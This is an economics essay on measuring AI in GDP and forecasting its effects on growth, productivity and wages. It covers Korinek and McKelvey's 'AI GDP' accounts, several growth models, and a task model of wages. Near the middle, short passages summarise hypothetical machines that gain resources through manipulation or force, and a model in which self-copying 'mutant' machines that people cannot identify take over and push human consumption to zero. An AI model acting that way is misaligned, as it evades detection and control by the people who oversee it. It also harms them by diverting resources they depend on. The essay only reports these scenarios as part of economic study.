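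Farach and colleagues answer that companies can start measuring AI by tracking how many questions it resolves, how accurate it is and how much time it saves. If an AI scheduler increases a factory's output by 15 percent, they would credit the AI with the gain. This works within one factory if nothing else has changed, but the factory may have bought a new machine in the same month. Statisticians would also need prices to add resolved questions to saved minutes.

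Growiec and colleagues admit that digital software is "notoriously difficult to price", so they use proxies and check which results hold up. When they allowed the content of jobs to change, the elasticity between human thinking and software barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.39, but software's share of total growth rose from 28 to 47 percent. Their proxies may therefore be good enough for studying how people and software work together, but they are too rough for estimating how much growth software has caused.

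A theorist can reply that some questions require a separate variable before anyone has the data. Edhan and Hellman, for example, keep AI's income separate to study when automation can pay for itself without workers' savings, a point they call "automation breakaway". Suppose the next round of automation costs $15 billion and owners save 30 percent of their income. If ordinary capital earns $40 billion, its owners save $12 billion, and workers' savings have to cover the other $3 billion. Once AI earns $10 billion a year, its owners save enough to cover that $3 billion.

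Even here, the separate variable matters only if AI's owners behave differently from other owners. If both groups save 30 percent, an economist needs only their combined income of $50 billion and could call all of it capital income. If AI's owners save 60 percent, breakaway comes when AI earns $5 billion, and an economist with only the combined figure would miss it. Statisticians could report AI's income separately within capital income without recognizing a third factor.

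## AI as an economy of its own that trades with people

AI's income could also have its own complete set of accounts. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) treat AI as if it were a foreign country that trades with people, and they estimate its GDP. Korinek, who earlier proposed adding human absorption to machine absorption, is an economist at the University of Virginia and also works at the Anthropic Institute. McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada. They want "AI GDP" to complement ordinary GDP, which they think still tracks human living standards well enough.

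### The island's accounts

Korinek and McKelvey imagine every data center and AI lab on one island that imports all its electricity, chips and human labor. The island's GDP is the value of its final products minus the value of its imports. Its main export is inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Training a new model counts as investment.

| Flow | Place in the island's accounts | 2025, $ billion |
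|---|---|---|
| AI services | Exports (added) | 164.4 |
| Training | Investment (added) | 109.6 |
| Electricity | Imports (subtracted) | 11.9 |
| Engineers who build and run AI services | Imports (subtracted) | 11.0 |
| Data-center staff | Imports (subtracted) | 0.4 |
| Chips and buildings | Investment and imports, which cancel out | 0 |
| AI GDP | | 250.7 |

(At one point the paper calls the services sold to people imports, which is true only from the human side.)

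In ordinary accounts, most of these exports are intermediate inputs, like the $25 code generator in the BEA's example. The $25 is already in GDP as the AI company's value added, so adding AI GDP to ordinary GDP would count it twice. AI GDP mostly shows how much of existing GDP comes from AI. Free chatbots are an exception. Ordinary GDP records no sale for them, but Korinek and McKelvey include them because they base their measure on computing power.

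People own everything on the island, so all its profits go abroad. Its GDP is $251 billion, but its national income, which covers only what residents receive, is zero. AI GDP is a gross figure, so it doesn't deduct the wear on chips, even though the island has to buy replacements from people. If half of the $219 billion in computing costs went to wear on chips and buildings, net AI GDP would be about $141 billion.

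Economists could draw up the same kind of accounts for elevators, and Korinek and McKelvey compare their method to tracking the energy sector. Treating AI as a separate economy therefore only changes its label. Korinek and McKelvey's growth figures depend on assumptions about prices.

### From electricity to spending

Korinek and McKelvey estimate how many hours each type of chip runs in US data centers. They use projections of the data centers' electricity use, each chip's power rating, and data on which chips the large clusters contain. They then multiply the hours by the chip's rental price to get spending. The last column below is spending divided by capacity, assuming that the chips run all year.

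| Year | Spending on AI computing | Capacity, in H100 equivalents | Rent per H100-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $36.9 billion | 1.1 million | $3.87 |
| 2024 | $90.5 billion | 3.4 million | $3.03 |
| 2025 | $219.2 billion | 10.7 million | $2.34 |

These figures show what the computing would have cost to rent, even where a company owns its chips. Korinek and McKelvey use the lowest contract price for each type of chip and hold it constant over time, so a glut or shortage of chips would not affect their estimate. The fall in the last column comes entirely from newer chips that do more computing per dollar.

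As a check, they made a second estimate from worldwide chip sales. It put spending growth at 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025, compared with 145 and 142 percent in the main estimate. They report that the two methods agree after allowing for the difference between worldwide and US coverage.

### From spending to output

To convert spending into output, Korinek and McKelvey estimate how much AI a dollar buys. They use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models, and track the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches each level of benchmark performance. This price fell about 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens as a year earlier. But models' answers became about 2.2 times as long each year, so a dollar bought only about 16 times as many answers, a 94 percent fall in the price per answer. Spending on inference rose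 nearly 2.5-fold in 2024, and multiplying that by 16 gives 39 times as much output.

For training, they rely on Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year. Computing capacity also tripled, so training output rose almost ninefold. Averaging inference and training, they find AI production grew 2,290 percent in 2024 and 2,271 percent in 2025. Real AI GDP grew faster, about 2,600 percent a year, because the electricity and labor they subtract grew more slowly than output.

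Such growth is hard to translate back into dollars. At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 was $31 trillion, about as much as the whole US economy, but nobody would have paid that much for the AI of 2025. At 2025 prices, it was $251 billion, and AI GDP in 2023 was only about $340 million. The growth rate is the same in both cases.

### Which assumptions matter most

Korinek and McKelvey have almost no data on how companies divide computing between training and inference, so they assume an even split based on anecdotal reports. If three-quarters went to training, AI production would have grown about 1,540 percent in 2024, and if only a quarter did, about 3,040 percent. The growth estimate also depends on the type of average. They use a simple average for production, but the Fisher index they use for AI GDP would give about 1,750 percent with an even split. The split has much less effect on AI GDP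 in current dollars, which would be $229 billion in 2025 if three-quarters of computing went to training and $273 billion if a quarter did.

They also assume that AI companies' profit margins stay constant. They set revenue from AI services at 1.5 times the cost of the computing, so the $164 billion of exports is calculated from that cost rather than added up from actual sales. If margins shrink, some of the fall in prices comes from lower profits, and output grows less than they estimate. If companies went from charging 1.5 times their computing cost to charging no markup within a year, inference output would still rise 26-fold, instead of 39-fold.

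The price index makes a much bigger difference. The table shows what other researchers' estimates of AI prices would imply for the same rise in spending in 2024.

| Estimate of AI prices | Fall in price per year | Growth in inference output |
|---|---|---|
| Bontadini and colleagues | 38.5% | About 300% |
| *The Price of Progress* | 80–90% | About 1,100–2,400% |
| Epoch AI | 92% | About 3,100% |
| Korinek and McKelvey | 94% | About 3,800% |

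Bontadini and colleagues track the prices of leading models and adjust them for fairly modest differences in capability scores. The others track the price of reaching a fixed level of performance, which drops sharply as soon as a small, cheap model catches up with an older leading one. A company content with last year's performance therefore gets the 94 percent price cut, while one that always buys the newest model pays about as much as before for something better. For the second company, the right growth rate depends on how much better the new model is for its purposes.

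Timothy Taylor, an economist who writes the Conversable Economist blog, makes the related criticism that quality adjustments measure improvements in a product but don't directly measure what those improvements are worth to buyers. Extra speed and power may be worth less and less once a tool is good enough. For example, a bookkeeper whose AI already reads every invoice correctly gains nothing from a model that can also prove theorems.

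Korinek and McKelvey concede much of this. They call the link between benchmarks and economic value uncertain and note that people use overpowered models for simple tasks. By their estimate, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality improvements had passed directly into final output, but they present this as an upper bound. They don't claim that errors in measuring AI are now large enough to materially change headline GDP.

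They are more worried about the future. Statisticians also underestimated improvements in semiconductors and the internet, but those technologies worked alongside people, so human time limited how much they could add to the economy. AI may replace people instead. Buyers would then compare its price with a worker's wage rather than with the price of last year's AI, the price might stop falling, and the growth in capacity would begin to show up in GDP. This is a reasonable argument for collecting the data now, though it depends on AI becoming a close substitute for people, which can't be tested with the island accounts.

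### Who gains from the trade

Korinek and McKelvey describe the fall in AI prices as a deterioration in the island's terms of trade (its export prices relative to its import prices). They liken it to "immiserizing growth", in which falling export prices cancel out a country's gains from producing more.

The comparison goes too far, because the island's export revenue still grew about 145 percent in 2024. If electricity prices and wages held steady, the island could buy nearly two and a half times as much electricity and labor. A trade economist who measured AI GDP by what it could buy would report growth of roughly 145 percent a year instead of 2,600 percent. The rest of the gain went to customers, who got 39 times as much inference for about two and a half times the money.

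### When an AI's spending would be consumption

If people on a real island imported food, statisticians would subtract it as an import and also add it as consumption. Korinek and McKelvey only subtract the electricity, because their island has no inhabitants. Counting AIs as inhabitants who consume electricity would add back $11.9 billion for 2025 and raise AI GDP by 5 percent, to about $263 billion.

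Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues that economists may eventually need to count some AI spending as consumption. In standard economics, a company's profits matter because they go to human owners, who then consume. If AIs owned capital and had goals of their own, Kulveit argues, their spending on those goals should probably count as consumption too.

Steven Byrnes, who compared AI workers to immigrants, doubts that the distinction matters. A reader had argued that people can consume things for their own sake and asked how an AI could. Byrnes replied with an example from slavery, presuming that accountants treated food for enslaved farm workers like fuel for a tractor, as a cost of producing wheat. If a legally different system replaced slavery but worked the same way in practice, the food would become final consumption and GDP would jump, although nothing real had changed. He would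 rather ask how many AIs there will be and what they will do.

Economic historians have used both treatments. Engerman notes that a slave owner's welfare includes the income from the people he enslaves, whereas national income includes the final consumption of the entire population. Sutch's *Gross national product*, a table of US output for 1834–1859, also presents a "slave-economy concept" that excludes enslaved people's consumption and counts growth in their number as capital formation.

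Suppose free people in such an economy consume $60 million, enslaved people consume $25 million, and ordinary investment is $15 million. The usual measure of output counts all three, for a total of $100 million. The slave-economy measure leaves out the $25 million and adds, say, $5 million for the increase in the number of enslaved people, for a total of $80 million. If emancipation changed nothing else, the slave-economy measure would rise to $100 million and the usual measure would stay the same. GDP therefore jumps, as Byrnes says, only if statisticians had been measuring the economy from the slaveholders' point of view.

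The reader who disagreed with Byrnes offered a more useful test, based on the purpose of the spending. A billionaire who pays for rockets out of personal enthusiasm is consuming, while a company that builds them for profit is investing. By the same reasoning, even an AI that freely chooses what to buy is a consumer only if it spends the money on aims other than its owner's.

If agents spent money on their own projects, they would change what people produce. Suppose an agent earns $100 from households, spends $30 on electricity and passes the other $70 to its owner, who spends it on vacations. If the agent instead kept the $70 and bought more electricity for its own project, the people who used to provide the vacations would generate power.

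| | Owner gets the $70 | Agent keeps the $70 |
|---|---|---|
| Human consumption | $170 | $100 |
| GDP if the agent's electricity is a cost | $170 | $100 |
| GDP if the agent's electricity is consumption | $200 | $200 |

If statisticians count the agent as a consumer, GDP stays the same even though people have lost $70 worth of vacations. If they treat all of its electricity as a cost, GDP falls by that $70. Counting AI consumption therefore makes sense only to someone who thinks the agent's project matters in its own right, and that person would still want separate figures for people and AIs.

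The second column doesn't require an AI to be conscious or anyone to recognize it as a person. Korinek argued in 2018 that machines could gain control of resources by being more productive or more patient than people, or through manipulation or force. In his model, productive machines can benefit people, but the two may end up competing for resources in fixed supply, such as land or energy.

### Agents that buy, sell and own

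For now, agents mostly act in markets for someone else. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider agents that shop for people. An agent has imperfect information about what its user wants, so it will sometimes buy the wrong thing. If every buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are random and unrelated, the mistakes cancel out and prices still reflect what people want. But many people may use copies of the same agent, which would tend to make the same mistakes. If a popular agent favored one marketplace, for example, prices there could rise even though no one valued the goods more. National accountants use prices to add up different goods, so GDP would become a poorer guide to what people want.

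Agents that set prices could also affect how people and AI companies divide the gains from AI. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence from laboratory experiments and real markets that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to collude. If agents did this when selling AI services, prices would fall more slowly and AI companies would keep more of the gains that now go to their customers.

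Hadfield and Koh also discuss letting agents own property, because anyone an agent harms needs someone to sue. Governments could require every agent to have a registered person or company that is legally responsible for it. Or they could make agents legal persons, as they did with corporations, and require them to hold assets in their own names that a court could seize.

That would satisfy one of Kulveit's two conditions, but corporations show that owning property is not enough. They own assets and sign contracts, yet national accountants record no final consumption by them. Kulveit's other condition is that the AI has goals of its own, and the evidence for this is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models choose as if they had consistent preferences, but also researchers who question whether those preferences are stable.

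AI could divert resources from people even without owning anything. In a September 2025 draft of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than one for one, and people can't reliably tell them from the others. In every stable equilibrium the mutants take over, and human consumption falls to zero.

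Ordinary GDP could stay high while this happened, because national accountants count new machines as investment. The result depends on people being unable to identify the mutants, since an owner who could identify them would switch them off.

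## How the choice changes growth forecasts

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Economists who add AI to the labor force, as Cunningham does, tend to make forecasts near the top of that range, while those who treat it like earlier software tend to be near the bottom. Putting the same AI through several models shows that the difference comes from other assumptions, not from whether AI is labeled capital or labor.

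### One stock of AI in three models

Suppose companies build enough AI to do as much work as all current workers, and the hardware adds 10 percent to the capital stock. In a production function with exponents of 0.6 on labor and 0.4 on capital, counting the AI as labor doubles effective labor and raises forecast output by 52 percent (2^0.6 = 1.52). Counting the hardware as ordinary capital raises it by only 4 percent (1.1^0.4 = 1.04).

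A simple task model leaves out capital and assumes that AI can do half of all tasks, in any amount and at no cost. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks,

output = 1 / (average of 1/work across all tasks)

where "work" is the amount of work that goes into each task. Before AI, every task gets one unit of work, so output is 1. Unlimited AI brings 1/work down to zero for half the tasks. If workers stay where they are, the average falls to 0.5 and output doubles. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets two units of work, the average falls to 0.25 and output quadruples.

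| Model | Rise in output | Growth per year if the rise takes 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI as ordinary capital | 4% | 0.3% |
| AI as effective labor | 52% | 2.8% |
| Task model, workers stay put | at most 100% | 4.7% |
| Task model, workers all move | at most 300% | 9.7% |

The task model's results look high partly because it leaves out capital, which would limit output. With its workers and AI supplying the labor in the ordinary production function, and capital fixed, output could rise by at most 52 percent if workers stayed put and 130 percent if they moved.

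The task model also allows more AI than the other two models do. If there is as much AI as human labor, and people all move to the tasks AI can't do, AI and people each do two units of work on every task in their half. Output doubles, as it would if AI could do every task. As the amount of AI grows further, the tasks it can't do start to limit output. With ten times as much AI as human labor, output is 3.6 times its original level, compared with 11 times if AI could do every task.

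### Cost or human equivalents

Most of the gap between 4 and 52 percent comes from how the economist values the AI. Take an economy about the size of America's, with capital worth $105 trillion and output of $30 trillion a year, of which $18 trillion goes to wages and $12 trillion to capital income. The AI hardware costs $10.5 trillion. If it earns the same return as other capital, it brings in $1.2 trillion a year, but people doing the same work currently earn $18 trillion.

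The AI can be valued at cost or at human wages, and either value can be counted as capital or as labor. At cost, the AI adds 10 percent to capital or 6.7 percent to labor. At human wages, it adds 150 percent to capital or 100 percent to labor.

| | Output rises if AI counts as capital | Output rises if AI counts as labor |
|---|---|---|
| AI valued at cost | 4% | 4% |
| AI valued at human wages | 44% | 52% |

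Counting AI as labor instead of capital changes the growth forecast by at most 8 percentage points, while using a different valuation of AI shifts it by 40 or more. The choice of category matters because AI counted as capital replaces other machines, while AI counted as labor replaces people. The gap between the forecasts grows with the amount of AI. With ten times as much AI, valued at human wages, output triples if AI counts as capital and rises 4.2-fold if it counts as labor.

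A machine that costs $10.5 trillion and does $18 trillion worth of work a year would be an extraordinary investment, so companies would build more such machines until the return fell. The other large source of disagreement is how quickly they could build them.

### The same equations under either name

If AI can fully replace people and companies can build more of it, even the 8-point difference disappears. An economist who calls it labor might write

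Y = K^0.4 × (L + H)^0.6

where H is the number of AI workers, each costing c dollars. A colleague who prefers to call it capital can measure the same AI by its cost, Q = c × H, and write

Y = K^0.4 × (L + Q/c)^0.6

Both subtract the same wear and add the same investment each year, so they forecast the same output. Their forecasts would differ only if the colleague moved Q out of the second bracket and added it to K, because that would change what AI replaces.

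Erdil and Besiroglu add AI to labor and find that growth can take off, because people can accumulate every input that matters. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, reach the same result by treating AI as capital. In their extended version of Solow's model, capital replaces labor and so escapes diminishing returns.

An input that nobody can make more of, such as land, would eventually slow growth whether AI agents are counted as capital or as labor. How soon depends on how well other inputs can replace it. If land's share of income stayed at 5 percent, growth before depreciation would halve only after other inputs had increased about a millionfold. If land is hard to replace, its share rises as other inputs become abundant, and growth slows much sooner.

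### Moll and Imas's case against double-digit growth

Ben Moll and Alex Imas say that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10 percent. They still think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and decline to call it a forecast. They dispute predictions including Dario Amodei's suggestion that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year and advice from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s.

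A growth forecast can start from how much richer people expect to be in 15 years. Being twice as rich by then requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Growth would also take time to speed up. If it stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling output by year 15 would take about 6 percent a year for the remaining ten.

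This is a useful check on careless forecasts but weak evidence about AI. Compounding makes ordinary growth look absurd too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites the historian Ian Morris's point that continuing the world's average growth of 3.5 percent for another century would multiply output by about 30. And people's sense of how rich they could become in 15 years comes from economies where labor was scarce, and AI might change that.

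Moll and Imas's main argument is that double-digit growth requires five groups of assumptions to hold all at once.

One condition for fast growth is that automation spreads quickly through the whole economy. In the labor-only task model, if workers always move, 10 percent growth requires the tasks left to people to shrink by almost 5 percent a year, so that AI takes over about half of all tasks in 15 years. Jones and Tonetti base their model on past automation and expect far less. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* reports that their paper has output only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that may not be detectable until after 2100. Its objection that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model seems fair, since agents are much less specialized than past machines.

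Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives an opposing result. In the default version of GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI investment and growth, annual growth can pass 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, which surprised its researchers. But that growth need not last. In the labor-only task model, free AI that does 30 percent of tasks roughly doubles output and then stops raising it. At 20 percent a year, output would double in four years, and it could keep growing that fast only if automation kept spreading. GATE is a much richer model, so its limit on output may be higher.

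Double-digit growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI produces. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* credits Imas with the demand-side argument that when AI makes cognitive work cheap, spending moves to goods and services that customers buy partly because humans provide them. On the supply side, the post argues that "messy jobs" don't disappear just because AI can do many of the tasks in them.

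A calculation shows how much this form of Baumol's cost disease could slow growth. Suppose half of all spending goes to automated goods, whose output grows 30 percent a year, and the rest goes to human services, which grow 2 percent. If the elasticity between them is 0.5, falling prices reduce the automated goods' share of spending:

| Year | Share of spending on automated goods | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
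| Start | 50% | 16% |
| 5 | 23% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 8% | 4.3% |

Automated output grows as fast in the tenth year as at the start, but by then GDP growth has fallen to within Moll and Imas's range. Someone who expects faster growth can reply that AI would keep taking over services that people still provide, which would maintain the automated share. Companies also have more reason to automate these services as they become a larger part of spending. Things that customers want from a person would still not be automated, so the forecast depends a good deal on how much of the economy they make up.

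Moll and Imas also question whether anyone would buy the extra output and whether firms would invest enough to produce it. The worry about buyers is weaker over a decade than over a year or two, because the income from AI goes to someone, and owners who don't want more consumer goods can buy more chips. The worry about investment is more serious. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania in which automation leads to annual growth of either 11.7 or 2.2 percent, depending on how saving responds. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, too, halving the savings rate halves growth before depreciation.

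Damage from AI-driven cyber incidents is the least persuasive of the five. Even large losses lower growth only in the year they begin if they then stay at the same share of GDP. Losses would have to rise by about 5 percent of GDP every year to hold growth at 10 percent instead of 15.

The last assumption is that AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* argues that this could take surprisingly little automation. In its model, automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector, including research, is enough for explosive growth, and automating 8 percent doubles the growth path of output. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final goods production, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere.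 But the threshold doesn't show how long explosive growth would take to arrive, and Moll and Imas's claim covers only 10 to 15 years.

The five assumptions also don't all have to hold. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth can reach 30 percent with no technological progress, provided that AI workers are cheap and can do everything. AI that could run companies and operate robots would make several of the assumptions more likely at once, so multiplying their separate chances gives too low a figure for all five. If each had a 60 percent chance, for example, multiplying would give 8 percent.

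These replies are weakest against Moll and Imas's doubts about automation and spending. Those doubts are also why Moll and Imas reject the comparison with a million new workers, who could fill any gap in the economy, including the jobs that AI can't do.

### What the forecasters have bet

Moll has bet money on his view. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes the bet, which is on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession can't win the bet. Moll staked $40,000 against such fast growth, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 on the same side. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked a total of $60,000 on the other side.

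At these odds, betting against fast growth makes sense for anyone who thinks it has less than a 20 percent chance. The bet is therefore weaker evidence of Moll's view than his essay is. He would win even if growth reached 12 percent, but in the essay he calls anything above 10 percent extremely unlikely.

Most experts expect slower growth than Moll and Imas do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 percent a year. The experts predicted annual growth of 3.5 percent by 2050 if AI progresses extremely rapidly by 2030, according to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Moll and Imas say that AI insiders commonly predict double-digit growth, but the median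 AI company employee in the survey did not.

### How fast companies are building

The BIS, a bank for central banks, reports that the industry expects worldwide AI investment to rise from $500 billion a year to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030. The six largest American cloud companies alone plan to spend more than $800 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to BMO Economics.

If a third of the $10.5 trillion of hardware in the three-model comparison wore out each year, maintaining it would cost $3.5 trillion a year. Spending of $800 billion a year could maintain at most $2.4 trillion of such hardware. If the industry's expectations for 2030 come true, the world could maintain roughly the amount in the comparison, though some of the money would go to buildings and power equipment, which last longer. So the world could plausibly have that much AI hardware within a decade,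 but we can't tell from spending figures whether it could do the work of every American worker.

Rapid building also raises costs. Economists describe this with the capital supply elasticity, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when its rental price rises by one percent. If the elasticity is low, a rush to build mostly makes chips more expensive. Carollo and colleagues find that the prices of memory chips and other direct inputs to data centers have risen, a sign of short-run strain, although chipmakers can respond by building more factories.

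So far the AI boom has raised growth mainly through spending on construction and equipment. Harici's *AI boom creates analytical challenge for central banks* reports estimates by three Federal Reserve economists, Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen. AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points to the 2.1 percent annual rate of GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026. In another period, apparently the last quarter of 2025, it contributed 0.75 points before subtracting imported computers and parts, and only 0.14 after. These figures measure how fast companies are installing hardware, and a data center would add as much to GDP during construction even if its chips later sat idle.

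### Output per hour is rising, but TFP may not be

Evidence of AI's value once it is running has to come from productivity data. Axios' *Productivity is booming* (2026) reports an analysis by Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe. US output per hour rose 2.5 percent over the past year, compared with an average of 1.6 percent a year over the past two decades. But Harici reports from the same analysis that total factor productivity (TFP) was virtually unchanged.

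Output per hour can rise without TFP if workers have more capital or more skill. Tedeschi attributes the gain to companies using the capital they already own more intensively, for example by running factories longer or filling more hotel rooms. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve researchers attribute much of the improvement to higher investment and heavier use of equipment and labor.

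The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures look less flat than Tedeschi's. According to Wichita Liberty's summary, *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running*, output per hour rose 2.2 percent in 2025, and TFP rose 0.8 percent, down from 1.5 percent in 2024. By standard growth accounting, more capital per hour contributed roughly 0.9 percentage points of the growth in output per hour, and a more skilled workforce about 0.4. The different periods may explain part of the gap with Tedeschi. His measure probably also corrects for how intensively companies use their capital. Without that correction, TFP rises when a factory runs longer hours, because it produces more from the same measured capital.

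CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds a similar ambiguity. Compared with 2013–2019, growth in labor input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year, growth in capital input has also slowed, and output growth is about the same. With a weight of 0.6 on labor, measured TFP growth must have risen by at least 0.8 points. AI could be the reason, but CSIS notes that firms could also be shedding surplus hours they had kept on after the pandemic downturn.

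Flat TFP wouldn't prove that AI contributes nothing, either. Tedeschi's examples of harder-working capital include clusters of AI chips. If AI produces just enough to cover what businesses pay for it, growth accountants credit its contribution to capital and TFP stays the same. TFP would rise if AI were worth much more than its cost, as it is when economists value it at human wages.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on computing to run AI models rose by about $64 billion in 2025. If each of those dollars had done $15 worth of work, as in the $10.5 trillion example, output would have risen by almost $1 trillion and TFP by about 3 percent. At $5 of work per dollar, AI would account for the entire 0.8 percent rise in TFP that the Bureau measured. This rough calculation suggests that the average dollar of AI computing probably produced less than $5 of measured output, unless something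 else was pulling TFP down or the benefits will take longer to appear. Free chatbots used at home could be worth more, since measured output doesn't include their value.

This limit applies to the AI of 2025 and to how businesses were using it. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so the same technology could produce larger gains.

Differences between industries would be better evidence of AI's effects where people use it. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector, which includes software, has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than before, and much faster than in the whole economy. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that industries with higher AI adoption have had faster productivity growth since late 2022.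 But Tedeschi finds that the same industries were already ahead before the pandemic, so at least part of the association isn't due to generative AI.

Çakır Melek and Miller also find that a few industries account for most of the national gain, and that AI adoption explains little of it. Economists who expect bottlenecks and those who think adoption has just begun would both predict this pattern. If agents become common in health care, construction and government and productivity there still doesn't pick up, that would favor the bottleneck view. The information sector makes up only about 6 percent of the American economy, so it would have to grow about 50 percentage points faster every year to raise national growth by 3 points on its own.

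## How the choice changes estimates of lost jobs and wages

Counting AI agents as labor instead of capital can reverse the estimated effect on wages, because economists expect more machines to raise wages and more workers to lower them. Stiefenhofer's equation gave opposite results for this reason when AGI was moved from capital to labor. But extra workers lower wages only until firms buy enough equipment to match. In a production function with exponents of 0.4 on capital and 0.6 on labor, 20 percent more workers cut the wage by 7 percent, because they have to share the existing equipment. Once firms have bought 20 percent more machines, the wage returns to its original level.

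An AI agent competes with people for work, as a new worker would, but it also requires spending on chips, power and buildings. Whether human pay rises depends on how much cheaper the agent makes the work and how easily the economy can supply the capital it needs. Economists have to estimate both of these factors, whether they count the agent as capital or as labor.

### A model in which capital takes over workers' tasks

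*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counts AI as capital and calculates its possible effects on American jobs and pay by the start of 2030. It uses a task model with an elasticity of 0.5 across tasks. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers.

Five inputs describe the AI in each scenario:

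| Input, 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving where they use it | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Korinek and colleagues estimate the first two inputs at 14 and 10 percent for mid-2026, based on records of how people use Claude and on Census Bureau surveys of firms. Multiplying them implies that AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of human work. The 2030 figures are assumptions, and the researchers don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. When they surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran the answers through the model, the median results were close to the substantial scenario.

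### Why capital's owners take part of the gain

In the substantial scenario, AI is involved in 12 percent of human work (0.30 × 0.40) and raises total factor productivity (TFP) by about 3 percent. In a competitive economy, that gain has to go to workers or to the owners of capital:

(0.6 × rise in wages) + (0.4 × rise in the rental price of capital) = rise in TFP

If the rental price stays the same, workers get the whole gain and wages rise by about 5 percent (3 divided by 0.6). In the exact solution, wages are 5.5 percent higher than they would have been without AI.

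But when AI takes over tasks, firms need much more capital, and they bid up its price. Without AI, a $100,000 machine in the model rents for $11,500 a year, which covers $5,000 of wear and a 6.5 percent return. Korinek and colleagues set the capital supply elasticity at 3, so each 1 percent rise in the rental price increases the capital stock by 3 percent. In the substantial scenario, the machine's rent rises 4.6 percent, to about $12,030. Owners of capital then take about 1.8 points of the gain (0.4 × 4.5, using logarithms), and the rest raises the average wage by only 1.9 percent.

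Both wage figures assume full employment. Once the model includes unemployment, the average wage rises 2.1 percent, or 5.6 percent if capital is perfectly elastic. The table shows how the result changes with the elasticity alone:

| Capital supply elasticity | Average wage, substantial | GDP, substantial | Average wage, extreme | GDP, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6% | +6.4% | −9.2% | +21.3% |
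| 3 | +2.1% | +8.3% | +9.7% | +32.4% |
| 6 | +3.7% | +9.1% | +18.3% | +37.2% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +10.0% | +30.1% | +43.3% |

AI counts as capital and GDP rises in every row, but the average wage can rise or fall. So more capital isn't necessarily good for workers when it does their jobs.

### When wages fall

The average wage falls when AI moves a lot of work to capital without saving much money. Suppose a firm pays a clerk $100 to process a batch of claims. If AI does it for $64, the firm saves $36 and needs $64 worth of capital services. If AI does it for $95, the firm saves only $5 and needs $95 worth. The clerk loses the work either way, but the second AI leaves much less gain to share and creates more competition for capital. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the second kind "so-so automation".

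At full employment, Korinek and colleagues' equations give a break-even elasticity of about 1.7 in the substantial scenario and about 2 in the extreme one, below which the average wage falls. If AI in the substantial scenario cut costs by 5 percent instead of 36, the elasticity would have to be around 20 for workers to gain, leaving aside any effect on research. They also give an example that combines the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's disruption to workers and an elasticity of 1. GDP rises 7.2 percent, but total labor income falls by 4.3 percent of what GDP would be without AI.

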